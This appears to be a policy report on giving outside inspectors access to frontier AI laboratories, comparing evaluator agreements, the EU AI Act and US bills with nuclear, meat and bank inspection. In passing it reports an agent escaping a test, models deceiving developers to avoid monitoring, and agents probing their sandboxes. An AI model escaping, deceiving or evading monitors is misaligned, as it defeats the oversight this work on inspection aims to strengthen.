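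METR's task is the closest to real-time inspection because it concerns a stage at which models act on computers, and METR can set its own priorities within the run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which would be an inspector's main job. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

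The agreements weaken one practical objection to inspection, because two leading companies have found a way to give outsiders access to sensitive internal material while continuing to train models. But the companies can vary that access from one model to the next. Anthropic, for instance, kept a new Claude model out of British pre-release testing, according to the headline of eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

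### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI was still negotiating with evaluators when it dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that OpenAI said on 1 October that they had broken its rules on sensitive information, including in work involving an external evaluator of AI models. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that they allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation.

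The three then published an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, warning that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking about risks. They asked the company to protect open discussion and preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni later wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer.

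OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It declined to discuss the details, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Without the details, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both may be right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know.

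Existing law offers little help in such a case. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, but it does not cover reports to an embedded evaluator from a private organisation.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union's AI Act (2024) gives the Commission direct powers over companies that offer general-purpose AI models on the European market, including American ones. The Commission exercises these powers mainly through its AI Office. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will.

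Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical documentation that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to check whether they comply. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states, if the answers are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of scientists. The Commission can request access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it questions, or through other technical means, including source code. It may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

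Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that the evaluation revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can enforce these requests, because Article 101 allows it to fine a developer that deliberately or negligently refuses information, access or a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

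The Act leaves much of the procedure to the Commission, which has to adopt detailed rules called implementing acts. Those under Article 92 cover the conditions for evaluations and the selection of independent experts, and those under Article 101 cover the safeguards for a company facing a fine. The Act already requires the Commission to send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Implementing acts cannot create a power of inspection that the Act does not contain, though they can settle procedural details such as deadlines and file formats.

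None of this is real-time access. Suppose an agent escapes from a test in June. The Commission has to learn of it, send a request and wait for the answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the AI Office consults the board and asks for access to the model. It may be autumn before anyone runs a test, and the test would only show what the model can do by then. The company's logs record what the agent did in June, but the Commission sees them only if it knows to ask for them.

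The Act also covers unreleased models poorly. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market. Under the Act's preamble, a company that uses its own model purely for internal processes has generally not placed it on the market, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. The Commission's 2025 guidelines start a model's life cycle at its main training run, so an investigation of a released model can cover how the developer made it. But a laboratory could use an unreleased model to do AI research for months without clearly coming under these powers. The July attack, for example, involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Henna Virkkunen's view that the Act is enough to deal with rogue systems is therefore easier to defend for models that customers already use.

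The AI Act also does not let officials enter offices or data centres to supervise a general-purpose model. This was a choice, because EU lawmakers had given the Commission such a power over very large online platforms two years earlier. Under the Digital Services Act (2022), its officials can enter the platforms' premises, examine their records and demand explanations of their algorithms. The AI Act as adopted does give the AI Office the powers of a product safety inspector, which can include unannounced visits, over AI systems that a company builds on its own model. However, these powers concern products such as a finished chatbot, and would be a weak legal basis for keeping an inspector in a laboratory during a training run.

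### Australia's guardrails

In September 2024, Australia's government published a proposals paper for a law with ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and general-purpose models. Developers would have had to test their models, keep records that outsiders could use to check compliance, and complete a conformity assessment, which they could sometimes carry out themselves. In December 2025 the government's National AI Plan relied on existing laws and a new AI safety institute instead. According to ITPro, the incidents that companies admitted to after the July attack included the hacking of an Australian government website. Even if Australia later passes a law, its inspectors would have no power to enter sites abroad, where the leading developers do most of their training.

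### State laws in the United States

Most of the leading developers are in California, where SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

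Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that California's SB 53 relies on companies to design and disclose their own safety practices, and on government bodies to check the claims. The checking is the weaker part, because the state receives reports but has no right to enter a laboratory, test a model or question an engineer. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if someone dies or is hurt. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another firm that injures nobody may meet neither test. Singer and colleagues want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

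California can also sue a company and seek documents and testimony about past events with a court's help. In November it sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about evaluators. SB 813 sets standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. The laws may make it easier to find a competent evaluator, but neither appears to require developers to let one in. Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the companies that develop the most powerful systems. The group was due to report in November but had apparently not published a recommendation by early December.

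Drafts of both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required outside audits, but legislators dropped the requirement from the final texts, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. On audits, both laws only require developers to disclose whether they used an outside auditor. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties under the act are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires an outside evaluation. A Michigan bill would do the same but is far from passing.

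People disagree about whether legal compulsion improves evaluations. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned in Jefferson Public Radio's report that companies tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to comply with a law, and that assessors then struggle to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries more about companies that stage tests to reassure the public, which she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent. Both problems are plausible. A company that wants METR there will tell its staff to be helpful, as Anthropic has done. A statute can't create that goodwill, but it can require a company to keep giving an evaluator access after she finds something embarrassing.

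### Federal powers and proposals

The federal government also relies mainly on consent. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. According to CSIS, the White House considered requiring a review before release after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities. The executive order it issued in June kept the review voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has opened an investigation of the AI companies. It can compel them to produce documents and testimony, but it has no standing right to watch a model being trained.

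Several proposals in Congress would add to these powers. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would require audits and assessments that vary with a developer's revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess how companies work and how they respond to the risks they detect. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development in the event of an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. The previous section's model clause also grants a power to stop work, but it gives that power to inspectors and only for short emergencies. To act in time under the bill, the secretary would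 need to know about the danger, and licensed assessors who visit for an audit may not be there when it arises.

The bill as introduced would also prevent states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that Trahan outlined a different version on 19 November that would preserve stricter state laws. This version would also add disclosure and audit duties for companies whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. That would bring the law closer to covering internal deployment, on which California receives only summaries.

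The definitions in the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would probably exclude the attack that prompted the bill. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The Department of Homeland Security could order companies to slow or shut down dangerous systems, and companies that defied an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. However, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test of an unreleased model.

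An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give officials deeper technical access. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have to hand over code, training data, model parameters and architecture details on request, including the kind of information that METR may not see at Anthropic. The bill's main sanction is a fine of at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without complying, so it may never apply to a model that stays inside the company.

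Of the existing proposals, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short policy paper from November 2026, comes closest to real-time inspection. It proposes embedding a team of federal examiners at each company that develops the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models so they could review safeguards "as models are built". Federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels with required safeguards for each, and the examiners would check whether a company's safeguards matched the hazard. They would cover only national security, not content moderation or business decisions. The paper compares them to the Pentagon staff who oversee production inside weapons factories.

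The paper is an outline that leaves out much of the legal detail. It is unclear whether full access to facilities and models includes employees' messages or private interviews with staff. The paper also doesn't explain whether examiners could halt a run, how large a company would have to be for the rules to apply, or what would happen if it refused entry. It does propose civil liability for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks. The paper names no sponsor, and nobody appears to have introduced it as a bill. It is separate from the framework that Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, published on 7 October, which does not propose resident examiners. Under her plan, as MeriTalk describes it, government and independent experts would test models continuously, and developers would have to give testers and auditors the access they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents.

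### The instruments compared

The table covers the instruments that would let outsiders examine a developer's work or require the developer to report on it. For laws that require only reports, the last column gives the penalty for failing to file them.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who inspects | What they may see | Continuous access? | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms with METR | Voluntary, in effect | Six METR employees | Most systems open to Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data, privileged material or architecture | Yes, while Anthropic agrees | None |
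| OpenAI's four agreements | Voluntary, signed in November | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, Goodfire | Selected models, checkpoints, data and staff | Only within fixed projects | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal and external auditors | Safety controls | No fixed requirement | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91–93 and 101 | In force | AI Office or experts appointed by the Commission | Documents; the model through an API or source code | No | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
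| California SB 53 | In force | No one on site | Company reports, including summaries of internal risks | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | No one on site | Company reports | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved in 2026 | Outside evaluator | Material for a compulsory evaluation | No | Breach of the evaluation duty |
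| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Licensed private assessors | Company practices and responses to risk | No, audits and assessments | Civil or criminal penalties |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | Department of Energy | Code, data, parameters and architecture, on request | No | At least $1 million a day if the model is deployed |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Policy paper, no named sponsor | Embedded federal examiners | Facilities and models, in full | Yes | No amount set |

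No row combines continuous access with a fixed penalty for refusal. A legislature could combine them by giving public officials the kind of access METR has now and adding a fine like the EU's, though such a fine might not deter a rich developer.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lieu will join the House leadership. Democratic senator John Hickenlooper has made strong requirements for outside evaluation a priority, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

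Those majorities are too small for the Democrats to pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so four Republicans would have to join them. Trump favours "self-policing" and could veto the result. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join every Democrat. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain. Ted Cruz, the Republican who now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk.

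Congress is more likely to require audits and incident reports than resident examiners, because the first two are already in bipartisan bills. Even that agreement is fragile, as Obernolte had not accepted Trahan's changes to the FRONTIER Act by the end of November, and she may go ahead without him.

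## Inspectors who stay on site in other industries

American law already allows the government to station inspectors in nuclear power plants, slaughterhouses and the largest banks. The November policy paper proposes embedding federal examiners at AI companies, using weapons factories as its model. The nuclear and banking inspectors are a better test of the idea because official reviews have examined how they failed.

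### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, keeps two resident inspectors at each operating plant. Its predecessor tried the idea between 1974 and 1976, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*, and the NRC assigned its first 20 residents in 1978. The accident at Three Mile Island the next year sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating site had residents.

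Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants have a right of entry under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and a regulation, 10 CFR 50.70. A licence holder must open its records, premises and activities to inspection. It must also give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have shown identification and met the security, radiation and personal safety rules. It must provide them with a rent-free office where nobody can watch or overhear them. Its staff may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

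An AI statute that borrowed this wording would have to specify which employees' access inspectors would get, which OpenAI did not do when it promised evaluators "employee-like access". The statute would also have to adapt the ban on announcing inspectors, because a company's access logs can show managers which files an inspector has opened and therefore what she suspects.

Resident inspectors read control room logs, watch repairs and tests, and ask workers about safety concerns, according to a backgrounder from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They cannot shut down a reactor themselves, but they report problems to the operator and to their superiors, and the NRC can then modify, suspend or revoke the licence. By 2004 the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress. It gave that order in 1987, after discovering control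 room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Operators who find a leak in the reactor's pressure boundary have to shut down within 36 hours, even without an order.

The nuclear industry pays for most of this inspection. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) explains that the agency must recover its annual budget through fees as far as practicable, and under its fee rules the agency bills the plant for a resident inspector's time. The plant cannot choose a cheaper or more agreeable inspector, unlike an AI company that pays an evaluator it selected.

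An inspector who spends years among the same engineers may start to see things their way. The NRC used to move resident inspectors after five years, which seemed to help keep them objective, according to a staff paper, NRC (1997). It later extended the limit to seven years, and in September 2025 to ten, because it had trouble filling the posts, according to *Staff Requirements*, by Safford (2025). The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* also requires residents to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, and their managers to assess their objectivity annually. These safeguards depend on having enough people. Seven resident offices fell below 90 per cent staffing in 2025, according to *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, by Aird (2026). An AI inspectorate would probably find it even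 harder to recruit, given what AI companies pay.

### Meat plants

Meat inspectors control production much more directly. Under the Federal Meat Inspection Act, which dates from 1906, a slaughterhouse cannot operate without government inspection and cannot sell meat that an inspector has not passed. The Department of Agriculture's inspectors examine animals before slaughter and every carcass afterwards. In plants that only process meat, they normally visit at least once a shift. The Act gives them access to every part of a plant by day or night, whether or not it is operating.

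An inspector can hold back a product, reject a piece of equipment, or slow or stop the line. She must immediately tell the company why, and the company can appeal to her supervisor, but the line stays stopped in the meantime. The department can also close the plant without warning by suspending inspection, since the plant may not operate without it. It can do this in serious cases, for example if the plant has shipped contaminated meat or its staff have threatened an inspector.

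The government pays for inspection during normal shifts, and the company pays for overtime and holidays. To prevent corruption, the Act makes it a felony, punishable by at least a year in prison, for an inspector to accept any gift from a meat company, whatever its purpose.

Applied to AI, this approach would forbid a covered developer to start or continue a large training run unless an inspector had access. A company that shut the inspector out would have to stop its run. But the government could also halt the run by failing to send an inspector. Meat inspectors keep working when Congress fails to pass a budget, but the NRC did not complete its planned inspections in 2025, which Aird attributes to the government shutdown. The law would need to guarantee staff and funding, or allow work to continue under remote monitoring when the inspectorate cannot supply an inspector.

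### Large banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, has kept teams of resident examiners at the largest national banks, where they can read internal reports and question managers throughout the year. No statute requires these resident teams, but the National Bank Act lets the OCC examine a national bank as often as it considers necessary. Examiners may look into all the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A separate law requires an on-site examination of large banks at least once a year. Congress could write an AI law with a similarly broad right to examine and no fixed schedule, but a later administration could then withdraw the resident inspectors without asking Congress.

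The banks pay for the examiners through compulsory fees based mainly on each bank's size. Examiners write findings that the bank has to address, known as matters requiring attention, but they do not approve individual loans or stop trades. The agency can follow these findings with a formal order, a fine or the removal of an executive. In urgent cases it can issue a temporary order that takes effect immediately.

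The OCC generally reassigns the lead examiner of a large bank after about five years. By law, a senior examiner must wait a year before working for a bank she recently supervised, and it is generally a crime for examiners to accept loans or gratuities from banks they examine. A waiting period would matter at least as much in AI, because an inspector's most obvious next employer is the company she inspects.

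### Monitors in power station chimneys

A regulator can use a continuous data feed in place of a resident inspector, as the United States does at power stations. Amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1990 required large plants to hold an allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emit. To measure these emissions, operators install analysers in the chimney at their own expense and take a reading at least every 15 minutes. The Environmental Protection Agency's rules (40 CFR Part 75) specify how to convert these readings into hourly figures that can support a penalty.

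The operator first has to show that the monitor works. Every day it feeds the monitor gases of known concentration. If the readings are off by more than a set limit, usually 5 per cent of the monitor's range, its data do not count until it passes again. Once or twice a year, testers take at least nine sets of measurements with separate equipment and compare the results with the monitor's. Anyone who knowingly tampers with a monitor can go to prison for up to two years.

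An operator might still switch the analyser off on a dirty day. The rules discourage this by filling gaps with figures that become less favourable as the monitor becomes less reliable. For sulphur dioxide they work as follows:

| Share of recent operating hours with valid data | Length of gap | Figure that replaces the missing hours |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours just before and after |
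| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to under 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours just before and after |
| 90% to under 95% | Over 8 hours | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
| 80% to under 90% | Any | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours |
| Under 80% | Any | Highest concentration the plant could emit |

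Suppose a reliable monitor fails for 30 hours. The readings just before and after the gap average 260 parts per million, but the 90th percentile for the past 720 hours is 380. The operator has to record 380 for every missing hour and use up allowances at that level, so it has a financial reason to repair the monitor quickly. The regulator does not have to prove that anyone switched the monitor off on purpose.

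The same approach would suit a meter that counts computing operations. An inspector could calibrate it with a job of known size. If the meter on 10,000 H100 chips failed for a day, the rule could assume that the chips ran at their full rated speed, performing about 8.6 × 10^23 operations, although 40 per cent of that would be more typical. A developer near a legal limit would then have a strong reason to keep its meters working. Scher and colleagues expect that tamper-resistant devices on the chips would eventually reduce the number of inspections.

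However, regulators can't substitute a worst-case number for a missing log of what an AI agent did. The agency also receives the chimney data only in quarterly reports, although the measurement is continuous. Quarterly reporting is fast enough for counting tons of sulphur dioxide, but too slow for catching an agent as it leaves its sandbox.

### What inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through the lid to its thin stainless steel lining. The corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years, even though the NRC had resident inspectors at the plant. The NRC later estimated, with a good deal of uncertainty, that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

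The residents had seen signs of the leak. The GAO reports that the plant's unexplained coolant loss rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998. The operator, FirstEnergy, repaired a faulty valve in 1999, but the loss settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, still well above its old level. Workers had seldom needed to clean the air coolers before, but had to clean acid from them 28 times in under three years. Filters clogged with acid and rust. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown one resident a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember seeing it, but said he would not have thought the condition significant at the time.

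More access would therefore have made little difference. The resident inspectors did not know what the rust and acid meant, and they assumed that the company would clean the lid before restarting the reactor. The company did not finish the cleaning but recorded it as complete. A specialist might have recognised the danger, but none received the information. Even the regional inspector who oversaw the work on the lid in 2000 did not know about the NRC's own warnings on boric acid. The regional office was short of staff and paid less attention to Davis-Besse because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer.

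The leak also stayed below the legal limit of one gallon a minute, so it looked minor. Charting the leak rate might have led inspectors to ask questions long before it reached the limit. In 2005 the NRC revised its guidance to emphasise that resident inspectors should not track minor findings or look for trends in them, and the March 2025 version still requires managers to prevent this. The rule has some justification, because inspectors can waste a company's time on trivia. But somebody in the inspectorate has to look for slow changes that break no rule. At an AI company, these might be agents testing the limits of their sandbox slightly more often each month.

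Even when the NRC became concerned, it hesitated. In 2001 another plant found serious cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor lid, and the NRC asked similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its planned shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then accepted a mid-February shutdown instead. The agency's inspector general found that staff had allowed the delay largely because of the cost to FirstEnergy, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. The NRC's chairman rejected the criticism, and an official in the inspector general's office told ENR that the report did not accuse staff of sacrificing public safety. The NRC was less defensive about the residents' work. *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004) notes that by January 2004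 a senior official had acknowledged an "institutional failure" in the agency's oversight of the 2000 shutdown.

The agency has since become more confident in the industry, and in March 2026 it adopted changes that would cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent when combined with changes made in 2025 and security changes still proposed. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) cites 25 years of improving performance and inspections that seldom found anything. The agency may well be right, but Davis-Besse also had good ratings until workers found the hole. An AI inspectorate would have no such record to justify inspecting less often.

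### What examiners did not act on at Silicon Valley Bank

At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors understood more of the problem and still acted too slowly. The bank's assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, from $71 billion to $211 billion. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of the deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to move their money at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew $42 billion, and California's regulator closed the bank the next day.

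The Federal Reserve supervised the bank together with California. In April 2023, its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, published the Federal Reserve's own review. It found that in 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners had identified weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. In the summer of 2022, they began preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to improve its management, but they had not completed it when the bank failed. By then the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers.

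According to the review, supervisors spent too long gathering evidence and seeking consensus. Staff also described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. Barr had taken office in July 2022 and favoured tougher supervision, so he had some interest in blaming the policies he inherited. But in September 2023 the Federal Reserve's inspector general concluded that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth and that examiners should have looked harder at the risk from rising rates.

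Resident inspectors at AI companies could easily end up in the same position, with a growing list of findings that everyone agrees are serious. A deadline for each finding would help, as would automatically referring missed deadlines to someone with the power to act. The inspectorate would also need to reassess its staffing when a company grows quickly, because a team that can follow one training run may be far too small once thousands of agents are doing research.

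### What would carry over to AI companies

The rules on access, offices, compulsory fees and later employment could move into an AI statute with modest changes, but the technical standards could not, because AI has few equivalents. Nuclear inspectors can compare a leak with a limit in gallons, and a chimney monitor can be calibrated against a gas of known concentration. There is no agreed limit on how often a model may deceive its developer in tests before the developer must stop training it. Inspectors could start with duties they can check fairly objectively, such as isolating test environments, keeping logs and limiting agents' permissions. For everything else they would need specialists they can call, and reports of what inspectors have seen at other companies, which the inspectors at Davis-Besse never effectively had.

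Companies in the older industries also need a licence or its equivalent to operate, which they risk losing if they shut out inspectors. A reactor needs an operating licence, a bank needs a charter, and a slaughterhouse needs continuing inspection. No federal law requires an AI company to have a licence before it trains a model, so regulators have no licence to revoke if the company shuts out an inspector. Legislators could create a licence, or make inspection a condition of large training runs, as it is of meat production.

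Speed is the hardest difference to deal with. The corrosion at Davis-Besse took years, which gave inspectors many chances to correct their mistake. An escaped agent may leave inspectors only days, as in July, which is closer to the pace of a bank run. The 72-hour stop in the model clause would suit such emergencies. It resembles the meat inspector's power to stop the line, which takes effect at once and which the company can appeal afterwards.

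## How international inspectorates got their powers

American nuclear and bank inspectors work for the government that licenses the businesses they inspect. International inspectors cannot withdraw a licence or call the police, so they can enter a site only on terms that states have accepted in a treaty. Those terms vary widely. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to negotiate much of its access with governments, while the European Union's nuclear inspectors can get a court order if anyone opposes an inspection.

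### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. Each state signs a separate agreement with the agency on how the checks work. These agreements are modelled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required...* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. The checks are meant to detect in good time whether a state has diverted a significant quantity of material to weapons, and to deter diversion by the risk of discovery.

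The method is mainly bookkeeping. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them to the agency, whose inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records and take their own measurements. Suppose a fuel plant began the year with 500 kilograms of enriched uranium, received 200 and shipped 300. It should hold 400. If the inspectors measure 396, the missing 4 kilograms may be a measuring error or a theft, and the agency has to state both the gap and the accuracy of its figures. An AI inspectorate could keep similar accounts of chips, roughly as the MIRI draft treaty's register would. It couldn't account for models this way, because a thief can copy a model's parameters without removing the original, so nothing would be missing.

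The state controls much of how inspections are carried out. It has 30 days to accept or reject each inspector the agency proposes, and if repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency can only take the matter to its Board of Governors, on which member states sit. On routine inspections, inspectors may see the plant's accounting and operating records, but they may go only to "strategic points" agreed beforehand. They normally give 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere, though they can make some visits unannounced. They may install cameras and seals only if the state has agreed to them.

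INFCIRC/153 also caps the amount of inspection. The maximum for a reactor is a sixth of a person-year, or about two months of one inspector's time. The two resident inspectors at an American nuclear plant together spend twelve times as long there, but they check safety, which takes more observation than counting fuel.

If the routine information isn't enough, the agency can ask for a special inspection, which may cover places that routine inspections don't. It must first consult the state and obtain access "in agreement with the State". The Board can settle a disagreement and, in urgent cases, call on the state to act without delay, but INFCIRC/153 gives no one the power to force entry. If the Board finds that the agency can't verify that nothing is missing, it can report the state to the UN Security Council.

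### What the Additional Protocol changed

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors uncovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The IAEA's annual inspections, which covered only the facilities Iraq had declared, had missed it almost entirely, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017).

In 1997 the Board approved a Model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, which states can adopt voluntarily. According to the IAEA, a state that adopts it must declare all aspects of its nuclear fuel cycle and give inspectors wider access, so that the agency can also look for undeclared activities. The agency must give at least 24 hours' notice before it inspects an undeclared location, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Two hours are enough for certain inspections at declared facilities,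 when inspectors already on a site for another visit want to see a different building there, and in exceptional circumstances the notice can be shorter. A similar rule for AI companies would let an inspector in a data centre ask to see the engineers' office across the road, leaving staff little time to hide anything.

The right to visit undeclared locations is limited. Inspectors go there to take environmental samples, and a state that can't provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring place or by other means. Samples are useful because enrichment plants leave traces of uranium that a cotton swab can pick up years later. A data centre gives off heat and draws power but leaves no residue that would show what its chips computed.

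The Protocol also changed how inspectors are appointed. If a state does not respond within three months, it is considered to have accepted the proposed inspector. Under the older agreement, the inspector had to wait for the state's approval. An AI treaty would need a much shorter deadline, since a developer could finish a large part of a training run in three months.

Countries with nuclear weapons have kept more control over inspections. In 1967 Japan and the European Community's non-nuclear states opposed a treaty that would require inspections only of countries without the bomb, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy...*. In response, the United States offered to accept safeguards voluntarily, except on activities of direct importance to national security. It later accepted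 an Additional Protocol, but the American regulation that applies it, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Complementary access*, gives the IAEA access to places outside the US declaration only as the US government agrees. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have nuclear weapons. Unless they accept far more from AI inspectors than they have from nuclear inspectors, other countries could reasonably object as Japan did.

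### Remote monitoring in Iran

The IAEA came closest to real-time access in Iran. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, including a 3.67 per cent cap on uranium enrichment, in return for relief from sanctions. At the Natanz plant, the agency installed a meter on the pipes to measure the gas's enrichment continuously. Previously, inspectors had to take samples and send them to a laboratory. Electronic seals recorded whether anyone had opened a container, and cameras monitored stored centrifuges and the making of new parts. Inspectors could also visit Natanz every day.

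This worked well partly because the meter produced a single number that could be compared with a legal limit. A compute meter would do the same for the size of a training run, but not for a model's abilities. The agency did not get all its information live, however. The deal provided for seals that reported their status to inspectors within the nuclear sites, but not for an alarm at headquarters in Vienna.

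Inspectors had to wait longer for access to sites that Iran had not declared. If they suspected such a site, Iran and the agency had 14 days to agree on how to resolve the concern. A commission of the deal's parties then had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had three more days to comply. Supporters of the deal could argue that 24 days was tolerable because traces of uranium are hard to remove. That argument does not apply to logs, which an AI company can delete in seconds.

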